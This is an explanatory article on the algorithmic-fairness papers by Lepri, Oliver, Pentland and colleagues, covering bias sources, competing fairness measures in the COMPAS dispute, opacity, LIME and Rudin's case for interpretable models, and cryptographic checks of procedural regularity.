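# Alex Pentland and Bruno Lepri on fair and accountable algorithmic decisions

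## The three papers and their central argument

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer models to make decisions about people, or to guide the officials and employees who make them. Developers train a model on data about past cases, and it then gives each new case a score or a category, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a prisoner is to offend again. Lenders, employers, police forces and courts all use such models. Supporters hope for decisions freer of human prejudice and whim. Critics reply that old prejudices survive in the data, and that the people affected can rarely find out how a decision came about.

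Between 2017 and 2021, a group of researchers around the computer scientists Bruno Lepri, Nuria Oliver and Alex "Sandy" Pentland published three linked papers on this dispute. They share the supporters' hopes and most of the critics' worries. They argue that algorithmic decisions can be fairer than human ones, but only if somebody measures the bias, reduces the opacity and gives the people affected a say.

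### Who wrote what

*The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016), the earliest of the three, discusses the use of behavioural data in public policy. It is a book chapter that circulated in 2016 and that its authors later cite as a 2017 work. Lepri works at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. His co-authors were Oliver, Jacopo Staiano (then at the company Fortia Financial Solutions), and two researchers on data and development, David Sangokoya and Emmanuel Letouzé. Pentland, of the MIT Media Lab, is not an author, but the chapter surveys some research that is partly his, including a 2015 study that predicted crime hotspots from mobile phone data.

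Pentland joined for the second paper. *Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* (2018) is by Lepri, Oliver, Letouzé, Pentland and Patrick Vinck of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative. It went online in August 2017 and appeared in print in *Philosophy & Technology* in December 2018. Lepri, Oliver and Pentland wrote the third paper, *Ethical Machines* (2021), published in *iScience*. They present it as building on "our previous work", meaning the other two papers.

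Six of the seven authors, all but Staiano, list the Data-Pop Alliance as an affiliation on at least one of the papers. The organisation applies data to problems of social and economic development, which helps to explain why the papers discuss poverty maps and malaria as much as bank loans.

### The "tyranny of data"

The title of the 2017 chapter adapts a phrase from the economist William Easterly. In *The Tyranny of Experts* (2014), Easterly attacked aid agencies, economists and think tanks for running development projects as if poverty were a technical problem, imposing solutions from above and overlooking the rights of the people they mean to help. Lepri and colleagues retell his account of a World Bank project in Uganda's Mubende district, which set out to raise the region's income by converting land to more valuable uses. Government soldiers forced farmers out of their homes so that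 a British company could plant trees there. Easterly saw such episodes as part of a cycle in which the experts' reasons pass for objective, the supposed beneficiaries cannot see how decisions are made, and nobody is held accountable for the harm.

Lepri and colleagues use "tyranny of data" to mean the adoption of data-driven decision-making under the same top-down rule. The Mubende story does not depend on a predictive model, so it serves only as an analogy. It is still useful, because the farmers would have lost their homes even if the planners had forecast the gain from forestry exactly. If the analogy holds, a better model would not cure the tyranny of data, and the chapter does not propose one. Its remedies concern who controls the data, who can inspect the decision and who takes part in making policy.

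The chapter covers what Lepri and colleagues call "social good algorithms", which strongly influence decisions about public goods and the resources that go to them. These goods include public health, safety, access to finance and fair employment. An algorithm can fall under this term without doing good. One example is PredPol, a program that marks on a city map the 500-by-500-foot squares where crime is most likely. Police in Los Angeles, Atlanta and more than 50 other American cities were using it when the chapter was written. Other examples are credit scores based on phone use, for people with no financial history, and forecasts of epidemics from call detail records, a phone company's billing logs of who contacted whom, when, and through which mast. Lepri and colleagues single out these uses because they can change a person's life, and because the agency using the algorithm knows a great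 deal about that person, who knows very little about its methods.

### Are algorithms more objective than people?

All three papers justify using algorithms, despite the serious danger, on the grounds that people often decide badly. In the 2017 chapter, Lepri and colleagues describe a long record of bias and corruption in the allocation of public resources, and see the turn to algorithms as a search for objectivity. The best-known version of the premise is in the 2018 article, where Lepri and colleagues write that algorithms might lead to more objective, and so potentially fairer, decisions than those of humans swayed by "greed, prejudice, fatigue, or hunger". In the 2021 paper, Lepri and colleagues list advantages that "can hardly be denied": machines work faster, process more data, do not get tired, hungry or bored, and take no bribes.

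Their evidence for that list is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the origin of the "hungry judge" effect. The study covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of the day or just after a break. The share fell towards zero as the session went on, then returned to about 65% after the next break. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, earlier prison terms and the other legal facts in the file. The researchers suspected that a tired judge defaults to the easier answer, refusal. They did not measure hunger, and a break also provides rest and may improve mood. The study does not support the charge of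 prejudice either, because a prisoner's ethnicity, Jewish or Arab, had no significant effect on the ruling.

Critics questioned the order of the cases, because the comparison works only if the prisoners heard late in a session resembled those heard early. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, reports that Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court personnel and learned that the boards typically heard prisoners without a lawyer at the end of a session. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and won 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation, but did not report how much of it remained.

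Glöckner (2016) raises a subtler objection in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, where a simulated judge unaffected by hunger produced much the same curve. Favourable rulings took longer, 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2. A judge who wants to stop on time, and who can guess a case's length from the amount of paper, puts off the long cases, which are more often favourable. With five minutes left before the break, only 12% of favourable cases would still fit, against 46% of unfavourable ones. Suppose 36 of a hundred cases deserve a favourable ruling, the proportion in the original data. About 4 of those 36 would fit, and about 29 of the other 64, so the favourable share would drop from 36% to roughly 13% without any bias. The explanation requires some clue about the next case, and Danziger's team maintained that the judges had no details in advance. Without any clue, the simulation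 still produced a drop because of how the original study trimmed the last 5% of each session, but a drop of only about 15%.

Chatziathanasiou concluded from this that there is no hungry-judge effect, and warned lawyers in particular against citing it as an argument for artificial intelligence. He argued that if Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem.

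The first half of that verdict now looks too strong. For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025), Meier, Levav and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, collected new files on 804 rulings from the same setting. The rate of parole fell from about 60% to around 30% over a session, roughly half the drop in the famous study. The presence of a lawyer did not explain the drop, and they found little sign that judges were aiming at a fixed session length. It remains unclear how the order of cases was set. In 2011 the researchers wrote that it depended on when lawyers arrived, but according to officials cited in the 2025 paper, the prison service set it at random. Hemrajani and Hobert's *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (2024) adds support from outside Israel, finding that traffic judges in Arkansas were less likely to dismiss charges late in a session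 than early on.

Long sessions probably do affect judges, though less than is often claimed, and hunger as the cause is still a guess. Even so, this is a weak reason to bring in a model, since Meier and colleagues mention a much simpler remedy, making judges take breaks.

Lepri and colleagues make a better argument elsewhere in the 2021 article, which they take from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors. It is very hard to show that a person has discriminated, because people seldom spell out how they weighed a case. But anyone who builds a model has to specify what it should predict and from which data, and an investigator can examine those choices. The argument doesn't depend on the parole study, but it does require that the investigator get access, which is why Kleinberg's group calls for changes in law and regulation.

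Lepri and colleagues also became more cautious in their claims about how reliable automation would be. They discuss the background checks that employers and landlords order from outside companies, where simple mistakes such as confusing one person with another have harmed hundreds of thousands of people. In the 2017 chapter they wrote that full automation was "bound to" make such mistakes disappear, but in the 2018 article they expected only that the mistakes might decrease. In both, they warn that tracing the cause of an unfair result will take far more effort once the model is complex.

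### How well can a model predict a life?

Algorithms can predict individual lives poorly, and when they do, their freedom from fatigue is of little use. Lepri and colleagues describe a mass collaboration, published by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, in which 160 research teams tried to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades, a child's perseverance or "grit", and whether the household would be evicted. The teams used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows American children and their households over many years. The best machine-learning predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of simple baseline models.

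The resulting advice to policymakers was to ask, before adopting a model, whether it can be accurate enough for the decision at hand and whether it is significantly more accurate than simple statistics or expert judgment. The comparison was with simple models, not human forecasters, so it does not show whether a social worker would have predicted better or worse. It does undermine the idea that a rich data set and a sophisticated method are enough to produce a forecast worth acting on. An agency has little excuse for using a model that nobody can interpret when a short formula does nearly as well.

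People also care about more than accuracy. Lepri and colleagues describe an online experiment by Min Kyung Lee in which participants read about a managerial decision made by either a person or an algorithm. For mechanical tasks, such as processing large amounts of data, participants rated the two as equally fair and trustworthy. For tasks that called for subjective judgment or emotional skill, they rated the algorithm as less fair and less trustworthy. These ratings of written descriptions measure acceptance more than the quality of the decisions.

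### What the authors mean by fair, transparent and accountable

A model that treats every case alike can still be unfair under the papers' own definitions. In the 2018 article, Lepri and colleagues define fairness as the lack of discrimination or bias in decisions. They take their definition of discrimination from the legal scholar Christa Tobler, who includes both applying different rules to comparable situations and applying the same rule to different situations. A judge who is lenient at nine and harsh at noon applies different rules to comparable prisoners. A model that doesn't tire avoids this, but it can still discriminate by applying the same rule to people in different situations. For example, if a lender requires ten years of local credit history from every applicant, recent immigrants who have always paid their debts get no loan. Which differences between people should count is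 partly a moral question, and the mathematical measures of fairness lead to conflicting answers.

In the same article, transparency means openness about the data and how the model works, so that people can understand it. Accountability means that someone accepts responsibility for the decision, and in the 2021 article Lepri and colleagues stress clarity about who that is. A system can be transparent without being accountable. For example, a city could publish all its code and still leave a family unsure whether the housing office, the software company or the official at the desk must answer for a wrongful refusal. The authors regard transparency as the usual route to accountability, but say it is sometimes not enough and sometimes not needed.

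The three papers differ in which problems they emphasize. The 2017 chapter sets three requirements: people should own and control their personal data, algorithms should be transparent and accountable, and governments should try out data-driven policies in "living labs", communities of volunteers who test new ideas in everyday life. It describes discrimination as a danger but sets no separate requirement for it. In 2018 Lepri and colleagues focused on discrimination and lack of transparency, and explicitly left out data ownership, privacy, informed consent and the public's limited understanding of algorithms. They still touch on privacy at the end, when they describe the Open Algorithms project (OPAL), which sends approved algorithms to a company's data instead of releasing the data.

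The 2021 article restores privacy and ownership as the first of three requirements, alongside transparency with accountability, and fairness. It no longer lists living labs, although Lepri and colleagues still want citizens to help develop and evaluate these systems in the real world. The 2017 chapter also describes explicit consent as crucial whenever algorithms for the public good use personal information. In the 2018 article, Lepri and colleagues repeat this condition in a one-sentence summary of the chapter but don't develop it.

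All three papers are mainly reviews that sort and assess work by others in computer science, law and philosophy. They report no new experiments and propose no fairness measure or method of explanation of their own. They also describe a few projects in which the authors or their institutions take part, including OPAL and a living lab that Lepri's institute launched with the MIT Media Lab and two telephone companies.

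## Checking for discrimination and choosing a measure of fairness

In these papers, a fair system is one free of bias and discrimination, so anyone who wants to build one has to find out where bias could get in. Lepri and colleagues list four sources of bias in the 2017 chapter and repeat the list in the 2018 article.

### Where bias enters

An algorithm can discriminate if its developers give an input too much weight. A policing model that relies heavily on postcodes, for example, can mark poor African-American neighbourhoods as areas of crime, and officers then target the people who live there. Using an algorithm at all can also discriminate, because sorting people into categories is often a step towards treating them differently. An agency may also use a model in a setting it does not suit. Officials may also cite biased data as a reason to adopt an algorithm, and later cite the same data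 as proof that the algorithm works.

Lepri and colleagues also describe credit card companies that cut some customers' limits because other people who shopped at the same places had repaid badly. The customers' own payment history played no part. This looks plainly unjust, but it is harder to say why, since statistical prediction always involves judging a person partly by the record of similar people. The objection has to be that shopping at the same places is a poor reason for grouping people, or that it works as a proxy, which is permitted data that reveals forbidden data such as race.

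Several of the authors had built a system to which a reader can apply the list. In *Once Upon a Crime* (2014), Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues, including Staiano, Oliver and Pentland, tried to predict which small areas of London would be crime hotspots. The phone company Telefónica supplied hourly estimates of how many people were in each of 124,119 cells of the city, with their age, sex and whether they were at home, at work or visiting. The estimates covered three weeks in December 2012 and early January 2013. The team added 68 official statistics on subjects such as unemployment, migration and house prices.

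A cell counted as "high crime" if it had more than the median of five reported crimes in January 2013. The team trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It was right 69.54% of the time, compared with 53.15% for always guessing the more common label and 62.18% for a model that used only the official statistics.

The phone data clearly helped, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The labels for training and testing came from the same month, so the test measured how well the model could fill gaps in January's map. The team also had December's crime figures but did not compare the model with the obvious simple baseline, which is to assume that December's hotspots will also be January's.

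An auditor could raise questions about each of the four sources. The final model's 68 variables include the share of residents born abroad, though no official statistic ranked among the 20 most useful. Bogomolov and colleagues suggest that police could use the predictions to decide where to focus their efforts, in which case an area's label would affect how officers treat its residents. The team trained the model on data from three weeks around Christmas in one city, so using it in July or in Milan would require a new test. The label is also crude, because a cell counts as "high crime" whether it has six reports of anti-social behaviour or 289 reports of any kind.

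The biggest worry is that the labels measured only reported crime. Bogomolov and colleagues note that people in some areas are less inclined to report, and they count this in their model's favour, since it can flag a place with few recent reports if the place resembles known hotspots. This only partly solves the problem, because the model learned what a hotspot looks like from the same reports. If people in a whole type of neighbourhood seldom call the police, the model will learn that such neighbourhoods are safe. If police then sent more officers to the predicted hotspots, they would probably record more crime there, and retraining the model on those records would reinforce the prediction. This feedback is a risk that the study did not observe, since nobody in it put the model to use.

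The 2017 chapter described police tools then in use, but most of the best known have since been abandoned. Chicago's police stopped using their list of high-risk individuals in 2019. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year, although its police had reported a dramatic fall in burglaries after adopting prediction software. PredPol's maker, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

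### Why deleting race or sex fails

Removing a sensitive attribute such as race from the data is the simplest remedy, but it fails when a model can pick up much of the same information from a proxy such as a postcode. Lepri and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors. Suppose the most talented students in one culture study engineering and the less talented study finance, while in another culture the reverse is true. An employer from the second culture who ignores applicants' background and looks for finance graduates will pick the wrong people from the first. To treat both groups well, the employer has to know which group an applicant belongs to.

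American lenders have dealt with this for decades because the law forbids them to discriminate. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what lenders do in practice. Many lenders check each variable for a strong correlation with a protected trait and sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Many also keep data on race away from the people who build the models. As a result, one engineer said, when a separate team finds a disparity, it tells the builders to change the model but may not show them the analysis, so they do not know what to change. The testers usually have no record of race either, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

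### Parity, similarity and opportunity

If ignoring protected attributes does not prevent discrimination, somebody has to measure how the system treats different people. Statistical parity requires that an equal share of each group receive each outcome, for instance that a bank approve 40% of men and 40% of women. When the groups differ in the share of members who can repay, the bank must refuse some good borrowers or accept some bad ones to meet this requirement. Parity also does not govern which members of each group get loans, so a bank could choose carefully among the men, pick women at random and still satisfy it.

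In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork's group instead proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. Someone assigns each pair of people a distance based on how much they differ for the task at hand, and the model's treatment of the two may differ by no more than that distance. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

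Individual fairness depends on the distances used to measure how similar people are. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) calls the need to construct these distances the most significant barrier to using the idea. It proposes that a fair-minded human arbiter answer a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom, and that an algorithm use the answers to estimate the remaining distances. This makes the work manageable, but someone still has to appoint the arbiter.

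*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes a measure of fairness that considers only people who merit the good outcome. Of those who would repay a loan, for example, the same share in each group should get one. The method adjusts an existing model until this holds, and the paper illustrates it with FICO credit scores. It also shifts the burden of bad predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, giving the lender a reason to predict better. But the lender needs a trustworthy record of who repays, and Lepri and colleagues stress that such records are often missing. They add that the method can measure unfairness but cannot prove that a system is fair.

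### COMPAS and the clash of measures

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Lepri and colleagues cite the case in the 2018 article, but their sentence leaves out which label the tool was more likely to give black defendants. The original analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by the news organisation ProPublica, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

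The vendor, Northpointe (now Equivant), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics do not account for the two groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. It preferred to measure how often a high rating turns out to be right. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated medium or high risk were arrested again.

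Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties the competing figures together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool flags.

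An invented example shows where the equation comes from. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. A tool flags 500 people in A and 200 in B. In each group, 60% of those flagged reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of all reoffenders. In A, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In B, it flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and 80 of the 800 people who do not reoffend, a rate of 10%. The equation gives the same rates: 1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4 for A, and 0.25 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1 for B. The rates differ only because the base rate, p, differs between the groups.

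Suppose a court now insists on statistical parity and has the tool flag 350 people in each group. The tool removes 150 flags in group A at random, so 90 reoffenders are no longer flagged. It then flags 150 people at random from the 800 unflagged people in group B. One in ten of those 800 reoffends, so the new flags include 15 reoffenders.

| | A, original | B, original | A, equal flags | B, equal flags |
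|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 500 | 200 | 350 | 350 |
| Reoffenders caught | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 210 (42%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) | 140 (28%) | 215 (27%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | 60% | 39% |

The tool still flags 700 people, but it catches 345 reoffenders instead of 420 and flags 75 more people who would not have reoffended. False alarms are now almost equal between the groups, but most flags in B are wrong, and the tool misses far more reoffenders in A. Random changes are the crudest way to reach parity. A tool with finer scores could drop its least certain flags and lose fewer reoffenders, though it would normally still lose some.

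Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold at once only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

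Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, a the average score of its reoffenders, and b the average score of its non-reoffenders. With calibrated scores, the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect forecast, with a = 1 and b = 0, because b/(1 − a) is then undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds however the scores are produced, so a human judge who estimates risk faces the same conflict.

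The theorem applies to outcomes as recorded, and the Broward County records may be unreliable. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year data, so the exact percentages need to be read with care. A more serious problem is that a new arrest is not the same as a new crime. If the police in the invented example caught every reoffender in A but only two in five in B, the true base rate would be 50% in both groups, and the apparent conflict would come from the records. Measures that compare predictions with recorded outcomes cannot detect this, so the search for sources of bias has to come before the choice of measure.

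The choice should also depend on how a flag affects people. Chouldechova analysed the case where a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If flagged people get 24 months and the others 12, the average non-reoffender in the original example serves 16.8 months in A and 13.2 in B. The gap of 3.6 months is the extra year multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. But if a flag gets someone a place on a job scheme, the worst error is to miss someone who needed it, and the same tool makes that error equally often in both groups, missing 40% of reoffenders in each.

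### Who chooses the measure?

Lepri and colleagues conclude in the 2018 article that people have to study each problem and decide which notion of fairness matters most for it, rather than simply demand fairness. They write that the answer will vary with political outlook, since a libertarian such as Robert Nozick worries that removing society's biases may harm new groups, while Ronald Dworkin wants equality of resources. They call on researchers in law, ethics, political philosophy and machine learning to devise measures for different tasks and test them in the real world, and say that practitioners will also need a framework to guide them.

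The theorems support the case-by-case approach, because no single measure can satisfy everyone when base rates differ. But the conclusion doesn't specify who has the authority to choose a measure or how to choose one, so a panel of lawyers, philosophers and engineers could disagree about COMPAS just as ProPublica and Northpointe did.

Lenders subject to the same law use different measures of fairness. Black and colleagues found that every regulated lender in their interviews had a fair-lending team, but that regulators had never told those teams which measure to use. Many compare groups' outcomes directly and treat a difference as a warning, for instance using adverse impact ratios, which are related to statistical parity. One lender instead used past differences as the benchmark. It compared predicted default rates with each group's past rates and considered the model low-risk if it did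 not widen the existing gap.

A gap between groups can be measured as a difference or a ratio, so even the arithmetic involves a choice. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, showed that when an agency serves the highest-ranked people first, ratios between groups can grow without limit as resources run short. Suppose two groups of 100 people need housing, and the top category includes ten people from one group and two from the other. If there are six places, and everyone in that category has an equal chance, the groups can expect five places and one. With 100 places, they can expect about 52 and 48. The difference is roughly four percentage points in both cases, but the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.1.

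In the lending firms, the business side usually made the final decision. The fair-lending team could recommend a less discriminatory model, but an executive could refuse it and accept the legal risk. Some firms searched thousands of candidate models for a fairer one that lost no more than 1% or 2% in performance, while others would accept no loss. Several interviewees wanted the regulator to set a numerical threshold, although Black and colleagues warn that a fixed list of methods might have ruled out the more inventive searches.

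The prospect of regular inspections kept the work going, and that pressure has weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit. Disparate impact means unjustified gaps in outcomes, whatever the lender's intent. Courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still forbids such gaps.

Another way to choose a measure of fairness is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 85 people rate imaginary cancer-detection models for "Race A" and "Race B". When models trained on each group separately were equally accurate, or when participants had no such information, they preferred a final model that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest ratings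 to a final model that kept the gap. They rated it even higher than a model that raised the weaker group's accuracy to match the stronger group's, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. This preference is strange because levelling up would harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the figures they saw first.

The survey gives only weak support for any rule, because most participants had technical training, none faced a decision about their own lives, and the questions concerned accuracy, not flags or loans. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) plan to interview applicants, caseworkers and others, because a system can meet a formal measure and still seem unjust to the people affected by its decisions. Their project has no results yet. Tong's participants no longer clearly preferred to keep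 the gap when the group with the better results also had far more training data, a difference that an agency can investigate.

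## Making a decision open to explanation and challenge

An applicant refused a loan cannot dispute the bank's decision, or its measure of fairness, without some idea of how the bank decided. The obstacles to finding this out vary from case to case, and so do the remedies.

### Three kinds of opacity

In the 2018 article, Lepri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of opacity, using a scheme that the researcher Jenna Burrell published in 2016. Opacity is intentional when a company or agency hides how its system works, for instance to protect its intellectual property. It is illiterate when most people lack the technical skill to understand the system. It is intrinsic when the model is so complex that even specialists struggle to interpret it, as with deep neural networks.

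To counter intentional opacity, the article proposes laws that push decision-makers towards open-source systems, though it warns of resistance from powerful commercial and government interests. For illiterate opacity, it proposes better education in computing and independent experts who advise the people affected. Lepri and colleagues changed their advice on intrinsic opacity. In 2018 their main remedy was to choose a model that people can interpret. In the 2021 article, they describe using an interpretable model to approximate the black box, and concede that the approximation is usually imperfect. The applicant may then see only a rough version of the rule that decided her application, whereas an interpretable model would show her the rule itself.

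Removing one kind of opacity can leave the others in place. If a bank published its neural network, an applicant would have a file of numbers that neither she nor an expert could easily interpret.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

In 2018 Lepri and colleagues gave several reasons why requiring the bank to publish its code, inputs and outputs may be undesirable or insufficient. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) sets out these reasons at length. People who know the rule may game it, as tax cheats would if they knew which entries trigger an audit. The formula may be a legitimate trade secret, and the inputs may include financial or medical data that the law protects.

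Even full disclosure may not let outsiders check a decision. If a program makes random choices, they cannot tell whether an official ran it once or kept running it until a favoured name came up. If a model updates itself after every decision, the published version may be out of date before anyone reads it. Kroll and colleagues add that the code of a machine-learning system may contain only the method of learning, not the rule it learned from the data. A published rule also does not prove that the bank applied it to a particular person.

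Gaming is less of a worry for loans than for tax audits. Kroll and colleagues note that people mostly game indicators that are easy to change, and that one such as annual income is hard to change. If applicants raise their scores by paying their debts on time, the bank has little reason to object.

### Testing from outside

An auditor can study a system without seeing inside it by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs. The papers' main example is AdFisher, a tool that Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) describe in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. It runs simulated web users, gives them different histories or settings at random, and collects the advertisements that Google shows them.

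In one experiment, 1,000 simulated users visited job sites, half with their gender set to female on Google's Ad Settings page and half with it set to male. AdFisher trained a classifier on the advertisements that 900 of them saw, and the classifier predicted the gender of the other 100 with 93% accuracy. The most predictive advertisements were for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs, which appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. When Datta and colleagues repeated the test two months later, those advertisements appeared only 48 times, all to the male group, and the overall difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

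A second experiment tested whether the settings page accurately showed users their profiles. Five hundred simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, and about one in six of the advertisements they later saw was for a rehabilitation centre. The control group saw none. Yet the settings page listed no interests for anyone. Lepri and colleagues misreport this finding in both articles, writing that AdFisher failed to detect profiling, when it had detected profiling that Google's page did not show.

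The experiments show that a setting or a browsing history changed the advertisements, but not whether Google, the advertisers or some interaction between them was responsible. The sites visited included the rehabilitation centre's own, so the centre may simply have been paying to advertise to people who had visited it online. Such an audit also cannot prove that a system does not discriminate, only that a particular test found no sign of it. An auditor could submit matched applications and show that the bank treats women differently, but the refused applicant still would not know why she was refused.

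### Explaining one decision

A technique called LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, addresses single predictions. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the black box's prediction for copy z, g(z) is the prediction of the simple sum, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. A cap on the number of factors keeps the explanation short.

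Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% estimated chance of repaying. An applicant has high debts and a recent missed payment, and the black box estimates her chance at 40%. It would estimate 60% for someone with only one of these problems or neither. LIME tests all four combinations, halving a combination's weight for each change from her actual file. The best-fitting sum starts at about 69% and subtracts about 13 points for each problem.

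| Version of her file | Weight | Black box | LIME's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and missed payment | 1 | 40% | 42% |
| Missed payment only | 0.5 | 60% | 56% |
| Debts only | 0.5 | 60% | 56% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 60% | 69% |

The applicant would learn that fixing either problem would get her the loan, but she would also wrongly conclude that fixing both would raise her score further. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple sum may be unfaithful when the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case, and suggest reporting how well the sum fits. With dozens of factors, LIME can try only a random sample of the combinations, so two runs could give the same applicant different reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that it is a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

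LIME is more convincing as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The accuracy score didn't reveal that the classifier was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", but LIME's explanation for one message did. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

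Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to approximating a black box at all. An approximation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a person reading an explanation may not know whether hers is one of them. An approximation can also reproduce the predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. An approximation could closely match its output with the rule that a defendant is high-risk because he is black, although the model never used race. Rudin would call such rules summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

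### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can follow from the start. In 2018 Lepri and colleagues warned that such models "might yield lower accuracy", and in 2021 they wrote more firmly that simpler models tend to be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, especially for structured data (tables of meaningful facts such as income or past convictions). A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

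A short rule is also easier to challenge, because a defendant can check two facts about himself far more easily than 130. Rudin considers a form with 130 entries on which clerks mistype 1% of the answers. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

More recently, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* compares seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular data sets. The interpretable models were generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each factor, so a reader can see how a change in income or debt moves the score.

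This does not settle the matter for images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define. But a loan decision usually rests on a table of facts, so a bank that defends an opaque model as more accurate should have to show how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable one. Rudin suspects that the greater obstacle is commercial, because a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell a rule short enough to fit on a postcard. Where that is so, opacity that seems intrinsic to the model results from a business decision.

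### Proving that the bank followed its rule

Kroll and colleagues offer a way to check a decision even when the rule must stay secret. They aim for procedural regularity, which means the decision-maker fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect and then applied it to everyone.

The scheme relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope that anyone can hold but nobody can read, and the sender cannot change its contents later without being caught. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

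A bank could use them for a loan as follows:

1. Before it takes applications, the bank seals its scoring rule and cut-off in commitment A and publishes A with a reliable date.
2. When the applicant applies, the bank seals her income, debts and other data in commitment B.
3. The bank runs the rule, refuses the loan and seals that result in commitment C.
4. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C.
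5. If she sues, a court can order the bank to open the commitments and check that the contents match.

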